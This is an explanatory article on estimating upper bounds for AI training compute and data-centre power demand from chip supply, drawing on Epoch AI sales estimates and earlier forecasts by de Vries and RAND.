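# Forecasting AI training compute growth and its upper bounds from hardware supply

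## What an upper bound from hardware supply is

Companies train large AI models on specialised chips, and factories can make only a limited number of these each year. To estimate a ceiling on AI growth, forecasters estimate how many chips could be made, then calculate the largest model that could be trained on them or the most electricity the chips could use. Strictly, an upper bound is a value that the forecast quantity cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold, but many published figures called upper bounds do not meet this definition.

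Forecasts of AI growth often concern training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. An AI chip, or accelerator, is any processor built or used for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs.

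### Why forecasters look at factories

Forecasters usually predict training compute by fitting a constant growth rate to past training runs and extending it into the future. This method sets no upper limit on the forecast, because a quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually exceeds any number.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) extrapolated Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which had grown by about 50% a year for five and a half years, to $36 trillion a year in 2042. It estimated that making the chips would take about 50 million wafers a year, a wafer being the silicon disc on which many chips are made at once. That is 25 times the world's 2022 output on the 5-nanometre process, then the leading edge. Wafer output for these chips alone would have to double every four to five years for two decades. The paper calls this "aggressive", which is weaker than calling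 it impossible. Still, converting revenue into wafers lets people who know the industry assess whether enough factories could be built.

In April 2026 the chief executive of TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, told analysts that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. In July he said that a new process technology takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Most of the advanced wafers of the next two years must therefore come from plants that are already built or well under way, and a forecaster can count those plants.

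The count is less reliable over longer periods, because TSMC decides what to build by asking its customers, and its customers' customers, how much they expect to buy. In April 2026 the company expected to spend close to $56 billion on capital equipment that year; by July its budget was $60 billion to $64 billion. It had historically added no capacity to a process once that process reached its planned size, but in April it announced additional 3-nanometre plants due to start production in 2027 and 2028. A ceiling for 2028 computed from the plans of a few months earlier would probably have been too low.

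Capacity can also move between products. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* put Nvidia's share of leading-edge wafers at perhaps 0.5%, which in theory left room for a roughly hundredfold increase if wafers were diverted from phones and laptops. Besides wafers, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (fast stacked memory, made by three main suppliers) and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor dies into one unit (TSMC's version is called CoWoS). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, output "scales only as fast as the slowest link".

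### Counting chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is not very informative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore counts them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the conversion uses chips' specifications, chips that count equally can do different amounts of useful work.

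Even the raw chip counts are estimates. Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI mostly infers them from revenue and prices. The upper end of its 90% confidence intervals is typically about twice the lower end.

Shipments are the chips delivered in a given period. The installed base is all the chips in service at a given moment, which is past shipments minus retirements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the likely lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, but the database does not deduct retirements. This omission matters little while sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales had always grown at that pace, chips sold in the last two years would account for 84% of all the computing power ever sold, and scrapping every older chip would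 remove only 16%. The omission matters more as growth slows. If sales were flat and chips lasted five years, retirements each year would equal shipments, and a forecaster who kept adding up deliveries would badly overcount the installed base.

The database also counts delivered chips before they are installed, connected and supplied with power, so some of them may not be running.

### From chips to training compute

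The first of the two basic calculations converts a number of chips into FLOP:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, averaged over the run. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the organisation fills in its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

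Peak speed is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP per second) for BF16, a 16-bit number format used in training, but marks the figure with an asterisk. According to the University of Tübingen's notes on the chip, the figure applies "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips certain zeros, and is half as high without it. The peak for ordinary dense training is therefore about 989 teraFLOPS, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Counting operations inconsistently can cause the same error. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, which some software counts as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, because manufacturers' peak figures usually do.

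Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s that trains one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The example cluster's total is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.8 × 10²⁶ across typical utilisation rates. Epoch AI applied the same formula to ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developers reported using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100. At an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 40,000 times less than the example cluster's total.

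The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the past growth in training compute hardware supply could have restrained. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy institute, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of this growth to larger numbers of chips, 27% to faster chips and 33% to longer training. In a sensitivity test using the five largest models instead of the ten largest, Epoch AI found that the share from chip numbers rose to 48%. Factories determine the number of chips and their speed but not training time, which accounted for about a third of the growth, so any bound on training compute must also assume a length for the training run.

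### From chips to electricity

The second calculation starts from the same number of chips:

power = number of chips × rated power per chip × server overhead × PUE

Rated power is the maximum that a chip is specified to draw, up to 700 watts for the H100. Server overhead covers everything else in the machine, such as ordinary processors and network parts. Epoch AI derives it from Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, which consumes 10.2 kilowatts while its GPUs account for 8 × 700 W = 5.6 kilowatts. The ratio is 1.82. PUE, power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment, and it accounts mainly for cooling. Epoch AI uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. For the example cluster:

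100,000 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 138 megawatts

The two overheads together come to 1.97, which is the source of the rule of thumb that a site draws about twice the rated power of its chips. The choice of PUE has a limited effect on the estimate. On a second *Estimation* page, for its database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI cites average PUEs for 2023 of 1.14 at specialised AI sites and 1.43 across all American data centres, which would give 145 and 182 megawatts.

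This formula does not include utilisation. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic draws more than 40% of its rated power, because it keeps drawing current while it waits for data.

The 138 megawatts are a power capacity, the rate at which the site must be able to draw electricity. Energy use is the total it consumes over time, which at full draw comes to about 0.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) in ninety days and 1.2 TWh in a year. Grid planners often need the capacity figure, while national statistics and most published demand forecasts give annual energy. One gigawatt running continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Real sites have downtime, so a forecaster who converts gigawatts into terawatt-hours has to assume how much.

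### Three meanings of "upper bound"

A useful question to put to any ceiling is what would have to go wrong for the world to exceed it.

A chip cannot physically run faster than its circuits allow, and a data centre cannot use less electricity than the computers inside it (PUE cannot fall below 1). At 100% utilisation, the example cluster would complete 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and no software could get more 16-bit operations out of it. The limit depends on the number format, because the H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. These physical limits are firm for a given set of machines, but they cannot be used to work out how many machines there will be in 2030.

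Most serious supply bounds hold only as long as their stated assumptions do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calculates, for example, that if 1% of the world's power went to AI and chips became no more energy-efficient, the world's AI hardware could not exceed about 10²³ FLOP/s. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but both assumptions are doubtful. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would raise the cap more than fivefold over five years with the same electricity. The paper also suggests that power supply might expand to meet demand of 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP/s if AI were lucrative enough.

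Training time also has a conditional limit. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* describes a model, published by Epoch AI in August 2022, in which developers must release an AI system by a fixed deadline and start training when they can get the most FLOP per dollar. Starting earlier leaves more time for training but commits the developer to older hardware, so beyond some length, a longer run yields fewer FLOP per dollar. That length is an upper bound for developers who behave as the model assumes. Others may have different aims and could train for longer.

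Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that existing growth rates imply training runs by 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. They add that trends and technical possibilities in chip production would allow 100,000 times GPT-4's compute "if investment is sustained". On those numbers, chip supply would not limit training compute before the end of the decade.

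Unlike an upper bound, a high scenario is an outcome at the upper end of what a forecaster finds plausible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated the growth in cluster size, 1.6-fold a year, to about 2 million chips in the largest AI supercomputer of 2030. To check whether factories could supply them, it projected world production at growth rates between 1.3-fold and twofold a year, which gave 7.4 million to 144 million chips a year by 2030. The top of that range is nearly twenty times the bottom, largely because a modest difference in growth rates compounds. The supercomputer would take between 1% and 27% of a year's output, which the paper reasonably calls feasible. The 144 million figure is a high scenario rather than an upper bound, because it assumes that production doubles every year and nothing in the projection rules out faster growth, such as 2.2-fold.

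### How a sales forecast becomes a ceiling

Ceilings on electricity demand often start from a number in the middle of someone's range, whereas high scenarios are at least at the top of one.

Suppose a market analyst expects customers to buy 10 million AI chips next year (an invented figure). The analyst thinks this is the most probable result, given what buyers want, what they can pay for and what factories are likely to deliver. A second writer, interested in electricity, takes the 10 million and assumes 1,000 watts per chip, which is about what Epoch AI gives for a current one. With the overheads from the example cluster, the chips need 19.7 gigawatts, and running at full power for a year they use 172 TWh. The second writer concludes that next year's chips cannot add more than 172 TWh a year to electricity demand.

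Assuming that every chip is plugged in at once and never idles raises the estimate, but doesn't account for the possibility that more than 10 million chips are sold. If customers buy 15 million chips, and the chips average 70% of their rated power, consumption comes to 181 TWh, which exceeds the supposed ceiling without any unusual output from the factories. To get a bound from the same arithmetic, the writer would have to replace the analyst's 10 million with the most chips that the factories could ship if every buyer asked for more. If that were 18 million, the bound would be 310 TWh.

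## How much AI hardware has been sold and how large training runs have become

To judge whether a past upper bound on training compute was correct, we need to know how many chips companies later sold and how much compute developers later used. Epoch AI keeps the most complete public record of both. Its figures are estimates, and some are much more reliable than others.

### From company accounts to chip counts

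Nvidia chips provide more than 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales database, so the database depends mainly on one company's accounts. Epoch AI starts with the quarterly revenue that Nvidia reports for computing products in its data-centre division, which totalled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It assumes that 95–99% of this comes from hardware rather than software or cloud services. Nvidia doesn't consistently break its sales down by chip, so Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, such as the statement that the Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price, based on press reports and analysts' estimates, to estimate how many chips were sold.

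The B300, a Blackwell chip that began shipping in mid-2025, can serve as an example. The database's figures for the third quarter of that year fit together as follows:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 per chip ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100-equivalents

541,000 chips × 1,400 W ≈ 0.76 gigawatts

The 90% interval for the chip count runs from 461,000 to 638,000. Much of that width probably comes from uncertainty about the price, which Epoch AI puts between $38,000 and $49,000.

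The split of revenue between chip models matters at least as much. A billion dollars buys 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each or 27,000 B200s (an earlier Blackwell chip) at $37,000 each, but the B200s count as 68,000 H100-equivalents. Attributing that billion to B200s instead of H100s raises the estimated computing power by 70%, though Nvidia's accounts would be the same either way.

Other companies disclose less. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates their sales. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. The researchers assume that 65% of this came from custom processors and that Google accounted for about 90% of that share, or some $12 billion. They estimate the price of each chip from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's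 likely profit margin. They estimate that a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and sells to Google for about $4,100.

The TPU estimates were revised in January 2026, after comments from experts, to assume faster transitions between TPU generations and lower margins for Broadcom. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

The researchers estimated Amazon's chip count building by building. Satellite images and company statements indicated about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses by January 2026, and other evidence suggested that these were roughly half of the total. The resulting estimate was 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a figure that Amazon has disclosed. An early supply-side estimate was too low. The bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast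 production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, while Epoch AI's database has 2 million.

Estimates diverge most for the Chinese company Huawei. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, which may include only those made entirely within China, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 and warns users not to take its error range for Huawei too literally.

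Nvidia has provided the best test of the method. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. According to a changelog by You and colleagues, they raised their assumed prices after a bug fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, which makes the Hopper match weaker evidence of the model's accuracy. The 15% shortfall on Blackwell, which they left unresolved, is probably a better guide.

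These errors affect the estimated counts more than their growth rates. If the assumed price is 15% too high in every quarter, each quarter's count is too low by the same proportion and the growth rate doesn't change. A timing error, such as the one about TPU generations, changes both the counts and the growth rate.

### Fifteen million and twenty million

Epoch AI's database, released on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The total did not cover all of 2025 because the Nvidia accounts behind it ended in October. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave totals of about 16 million for the end of September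 2025 and 20 million for the end of December.

The number of chips also happened to be about 20 million by late 2025. The many weaker chips, such as Google's older TPUs, roughly offset the Blackwells, which count for two and a half each.

A forecast of chips in use should be compared with a figure lower than total sales, because chips take time to start running after they are sold. If that delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. There is little evidence on the length of the delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. But the full delay can be longer than installation, because Nvidia can book a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, some time before the final customer takes delivery.

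The total also leaves out some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's own and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because a bigger producer would have attracted more attention.

### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has at various times estimated the growth of AI computing capacity at 2.3-fold, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold a year. These estimates can all be right because they cover different periods, companies and quantities.

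The 2.3-fold rate is the oldest and describes the total computing power of Nvidia's chips alone since 2019. The 3.3-fold rate covers all the companies in the database since 2022 and corresponds to a doubling time of 7 months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 8 months. That period includes 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT and the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI fitted the period since 2024 separately and found the 2.5-fold growth described earlier.

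The choice of growth rate matters a great deal in a forecast. Over four years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies sales by 119, while growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies them by 39. The later rate of 2.5-fold also falls below the interval around the earlier rate, which runs from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year. That interval measures how precisely the data determine a single constant rate from 2022 onward, not whether the rate will stay constant.

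Coverage affects the rates too. The database has Nvidia's sales from 2022 and Google's from late that year, but Amazon, AMD and Huawei appear only in 2024. Adding up the table that Epoch AI published with its 3.3-fold estimate gives these totals for computing power sold, in H100-equivalents:

| Third quarter | All companies in the data | Growth in a year | Nvidia and Google only | Growth in a year |
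|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.39 million | – | 0.39 million | – |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5-fold | 1.02 million | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9-fold | 3.17 million | 3.1-fold |

Growth slowed for the full set of companies but sped up for the two with figures throughout. That acceleration is not a firm result, because growth for those two slowed slightly in the second quarters. Epoch AI judges that the missing data had a minimal effect on its growth rate, because the companies whose data start later made up less than 10% of total production as of early 2024. That share is about right for cumulative production, but Epoch AI fitted its trend to quarterly sales, and these companies accounted for a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. The October 2026 estimate largely avoids this problem by starting in 2024.

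Sales also come in bursts as new chips arrive. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%. Measured against the database's figures for the same quarters of 2025, TPU sales grew 1.6-fold in the second quarter and 2.5-fold in the third. For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet booked revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

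The stock of chips and new sales grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for a long time. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while the compute added grew 2.7-fold. With 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, this implies that about 13.3 million were added in 2025, 4.9 million in 2024 and 1.8 million earlier. The stock therefore grew 3.7-fold in 2024. It was growing faster than sales because, after the surge of 2023, the older stock was small compared with new deliveries.

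If sales grow 2.5-fold a year from there, the stock grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its growth then settles towards 2.5-fold a year. Even if sales stopped growing, the stock would rise by two-thirds in the first year. A forecaster who watches the stock will therefore be late to notice a slowdown in production.

### Gigawatts of chips and gigawatts of sites

The 10 gigawatts announced in January 2026 are the rated power of the chips alone. Site overheads roughly double this, so the chips would need around 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity once installed. This fits Epoch AI's description of total AI data-centre capacity as "roughly tens of gigawatts" by late 2025. The 10-gigawatt figure is slightly low because the table has no rated power for about a million older Amazon chips sold in 2024, which would add 0.4 gigawatts at an assumed 400 watts each.

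Mixing figures for chip power with figures for whole-site power produces large errors. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Dividing this by the world's 10 gigawatts of AI chips suggests that OpenAI used 19% of the world's AI hardware, while dividing it by 20 gigawatts of sites gives just under 10%. Epoch AI, counting only chips in operation, estimates the share at 10–15%.

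Converting electrical power into computing power adds another uncertainty, because chips differ in efficiency. An H100 draws 700 watts. For the same computing power, a B300 draws about 550 watts, a B200 about 475 and Nvidia's older A100 nearly 1,300. With the usual overheads, 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s, or enough B200s to make 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This estimate should be among the better ones, because OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity in this way over several years. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million.

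A forecast of OpenAI's computing power that missed the central estimate by a quarter might thus have been exactly right.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but in use a chip is often limited by the speed of its memory or its connections to other chips. When a language model generates an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, and in large models many chips must exchange results at every step. A chip with faster memory or better connections can therefore serve more users at the same FLOP/s.

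Prices suggest that customers care about this. The database counts the B300 and the B200 equally, but the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory, and Epoch AI estimates that it costs 10–20% more. Epoch AI's figures show a larger gap for the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules for China. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet it sold for around $12,000, about half the H100's price. Buyers therefore paid roughly three times as much per H100-equivalent as for an H100. They may have valued the H20's other qualities, or they may have had few alternatives.

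In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which measures how well hardware runs trained models (inference) and accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing power. Using this index, Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through many steps to complete a task, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the same hardware's computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. On these figures, each H100-equivalent in use could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

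This has little effect on ceilings on training compute, which count arithmetic by definition. But a ceiling on how many AI agents the world could run would have been too low by that factor after one year if it was based on a fixed amount of work per H100-equivalent.

### The largest training runs

Estimates of how fast training compute has grown are fairly close. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models of all kinds. Small differences compound, so over four years the low end of Epoch AI's interval multiplies compute by 256 and the high end by 1,296.

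A study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, allows the trend to be broken into parts. The power used by the largest runs has grown 2.2-fold a year, the energy efficiency of leading chips 1.4-fold and the length of runs between 1.26-fold and 1.5-fold:

2.2 × 1.4 × (1.26 to 1.5) ≈ 3.9 to 4.6

The product is close to the 4-to-5-fold growth that the study reports for frontier training compute. The last factor, growth in the length of training runs, seems the least likely to continue. Many runs now exceed 100 days, and the study projects that their length will grow by only 10–20% a year, because developers don't want to finish a model that newer methods have already overtaken. With the other factors unchanged, training compute would grow 3.4 to 3.7-fold a year. To stay on the old trend, developers would have to add hardware faster than before.

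In mid-2026 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula from the previous section, about 160,000 H100s could do this much computation in 90 days at 40% utilisation. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, enough to complete such a run in 73 days at the same utilisation. At the ends of the typical utilisation range, 50% and 30%, the run would take 58 or 97 days. An outsider who knew the cluster and the dates but not the utilisation could therefore misestimate the run's compute by a factor of up to 1.7.

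A company's new model does not always take more compute to train than its previous one. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. A forecast of the largest training run therefore should not be scored against a flagship model just because it is the newest.

In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that it had limited data from after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers don't disclose the details. If the trend of 4-to-5-fold growth continued from Grok 4, someone would have trained a model with 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. No such run appeared on the list, but this is weak evidence against the trend because a developer could have completed one without announcing it.

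Hardware growth gives some indirect evidence of whether training compute has kept to its old trend. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That is about fast enough to sustain the trend if training runs also become somewhat longer. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. These figures suggest that developers had enough computing power to continue the trend, but they don't show what developers used it for.

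Estimates of a developer's hardware can also bound the size of any training run it kept secret. If OpenAI had used its entire late 2025 fleet to train one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would have used 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times the estimate for Grok 4. The 90% interval for the fleet's size gives a range of 3.8 to 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic could double these numbers. Any actual run was probably far smaller, since Epoch AI reports that inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

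## Projecting power demand from chip and server sales

A simple way to forecast AI's power demand is to multiply forecast chip or server sales by the power each unit draws. This method requires no knowledge of factories, but every error in the sales forecast carries over into the result. The result also depends heavily on whether the calculation covers one year's sales or all the machines in service. Three such forecasts appeared between October 2023 and April 2025, early enough to compare their first years with actual sales.

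### 1.5 million servers a year

De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, projected AI's electricity use from the number of servers Nvidia was likely to sell. He called this more pragmatic than an extreme case in which Google answers every search with a system like ChatGPT. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that Google would need 512,821 of Nvidia's eight-chip A100 servers to do that. At 6.5 kilowatts each, they would use 29.2 TWh a year, about as much as Ireland. De Vries thought this unlikely to happen soon, because Nvidia couldn't make that many servers quickly and they would cost Google about $100 billion.

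He took his sales figures from an analyst's forecast that MarketWatch had reported in July 2023: 100,000 AI servers in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2027. For power he used the ratings of two Nvidia servers, 6.5 kilowatts for the DGX A100 and 10.2 kilowatts for the newer DGX H100:

1.5 million × 6.5 kW = 9.75 GW, and 9.75 GW × 8,760 hours = 85.4 TWh a year

1.5 million × 10.2 kW = 15.3 GW, and 15.3 GW × 8,760 hours = 134 TWh a year

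The two results differ only in the type of server assumed. The range between them therefore doesn't reflect uncertainty about sales, even though sales were forecast to nearly double every year for four years.

De Vries presented these figures as a scenario, but some publications interpreted them differently. Scientific American wrote in *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* that the servers would consume "at least" 85.4 TWh at full capacity. That is the minimum only if every server runs at full capacity all year, which de Vries did not expect. Data Center Dynamics described the range as a possible increase in global AI-related electricity consumption, though the calculation covers one company's sales in one year.

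The errors from several of the assumptions roughly cancel. De Vries pointed out that assuming full load all year makes the estimate too high and that leaving out cooling makes it too low. Omitting other companies' chips also makes it too low. Nvidia had an estimated 95% of the market in 2023, but de Vries noted that its share was likely to fall. Suppose the servers average 70% of their rated power, the data centres have a PUE of 1.14, and Nvidia has 80% of the market. The estimate should then be multiplied by 0.70 × 1.14 ÷ 0.80, which is almost exactly 1.

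Counting only the servers sold in 2027 is a bigger problem. If sales grew at a steady rate from 100,000 to 1.5 million, Nvidia would sell about 2.95 million servers over the five years, and nearly all of them would probably still be in service at the end. Their rated power would be 19 to 30 gigawatts, about twice the published figure. The estimate of energy use in 2027 would rise by less, because servers delivered during the year run for only about half of it on average. On that basis, all the servers together would use 125 to 196 TWh at full load.

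Forecasts of new sales don't include old hardware that is switched to AI. De Vries mentioned the graphics chips that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum until September 2022. If a fifth of them moved to AI, they could use up to 16.1 TWh a year.

### How the server forecast has done

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other site equipment, so the chips alone account for about 12 gigawatts. The multiplier comes from a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 machines. With the H100's lower multiplier of 1.97, the same chips would need about 24 gigawatts. Both totals assume that every chip runs at full power at once.

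De Vries's figure for 2027 covers only Nvidia servers sold that year and excludes cooling, so we need to reduce the 2025 total to match. About two-thirds of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold during that year, and Nvidia's share is about 60%. Applying these proportions to the 12-gigawatt total gives 4.8 gigawatts for Nvidia chips, or 8.7 gigawatts with the rest of the server included. If annual sales grew at a constant rate from 100,000 servers to 1.5 million in 2027, they would reach 387,000 in 2025, and those servers would draw 2.5 to 4 gigawatts. The real figure was probably more than twice that. The 8.7 gigawatts could easily be a fifth too high, because the proportions describe computing power rather than electrical power, but even then it would exceed the 2.5 to 4 gigawatts.

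Part of the error is that the number of chips is too low. At eight per server, the path implies 3.1 million chips in 2025. Nvidia had already shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October, most of them that year, and it was still selling Hoppers.

The other part comes from the power each chip draws. De Vries assumed that the servers of 2027 would draw about as much as those of 2023, but a B300 draws 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100. A server with eight B300s and the same proportion of overhead would draw about 20 kilowatts. If Nvidia sold the forecast 1.5 million servers in 2027 and all were of this kind, they would need 31 gigawatts and use 268 TWh a year at full load, twice the forecast electricity use.

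Global energy forecasts have also passed de Vries's range. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Gartner expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 31%, or about 175 TWh. Like de Vries's range, Gartner's figure for AI servers excludes cooling, but it includes all vendors and older machines. On Gartner's figures, AI servers should use more than 200 TWh in 2027, which is above de Vries's published 134 TWh and just above the 196 TWh that his sales path gives when we count servers from earlier years.

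Forecasts of server sales have become hard to check because the number of chips per server now varies. In 2023 an Nvidia AI server usually had eight chips, so 1.5 million servers meant 12 million chips. Some servers now have two or four. The NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack, which an analyst could count as one server or as 18 servers with four chips each. A later report of 1.5 million servers might therefore mean 3 million, 6 million or 12 million chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* avoids the problem by counting chips instead, and calculates power per chip by dividing the power of each common configuration by its number of chips.

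De Vries's later paper, *Artificial intelligence* (De Vries-Gao, 2025), starts from TSMC's packaging capacity instead of an analyst's sales forecast.

### RAND's 327 gigawatts

In January 2025 Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*. They projected that AI data centres could need 10 gigawatts of additional capacity in 2025, 68 gigawatts in total by 2027 and 327 gigawatts by 2030. All the world's data centres had 88 gigawatts of capacity in 2022. The projection depends on the supply of AI chips continuing to grow exponentially, as TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reports. RAND's newsletter, archived by Political Emails, does not mention chip supply in the passage that gives these figures.

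*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which EPRI prepared with Epoch AI, cites RAND's estimate that AI capacity was 10.7 gigawatts at the beginning of 2025. It compares this figure with estimates of worldwide electricity use, some of them also from RAND. The world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, and AI servers accounted for roughly 15% of that, or 7 gigawatts. If those servers drew 70% of their capacity on average, their capacity was 10 gigawatts. A count of chips gives a similar figure. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024, which would need about 6 gigawatts at 1,500 watts each. If that capacity doubled every ten months, it would reach about 9 gigawatts in 2025.

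RAND used a growth rate of 70% a year, the middle case in a 2024 study by Epoch AI. The study found that annual production of AI chips could grow by between 30% and 100%. EPRI notes that Epoch AI modeled how fast production capacity could grow, and that actual growth also depends on demand.

According to EPRI, RAND applied the growth rate of chip production directly to power, with no separate adjustment for efficiency. This assumes that the average chip keeps drawing the same power. A forecast that starts from computing power needs this adjustment. EPRI, for example, divides the 2.3-fold annual growth in the computing power of Nvidia's chips by a 1.4-fold improvement in efficiency and gets 1.64-fold growth in power demand. Adjusting a chip count the same way would be a mistake, because manufacturers have used better efficiency to make chips faster, and the newer chips draw more power.

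RAND's last two totals imply growth of 1.69-fold a year, as one would expect, but the total grows faster than that before 2027. A simple reconstruction explains why. Suppose that data centres add 10 gigawatts in 2025 and that each year's addition is 70% larger than the one before:

End of 2025: 10.7 + 10 = 20.7 GW

End of 2027: 20.7 + 17 + 28.9 = 66.6 GW

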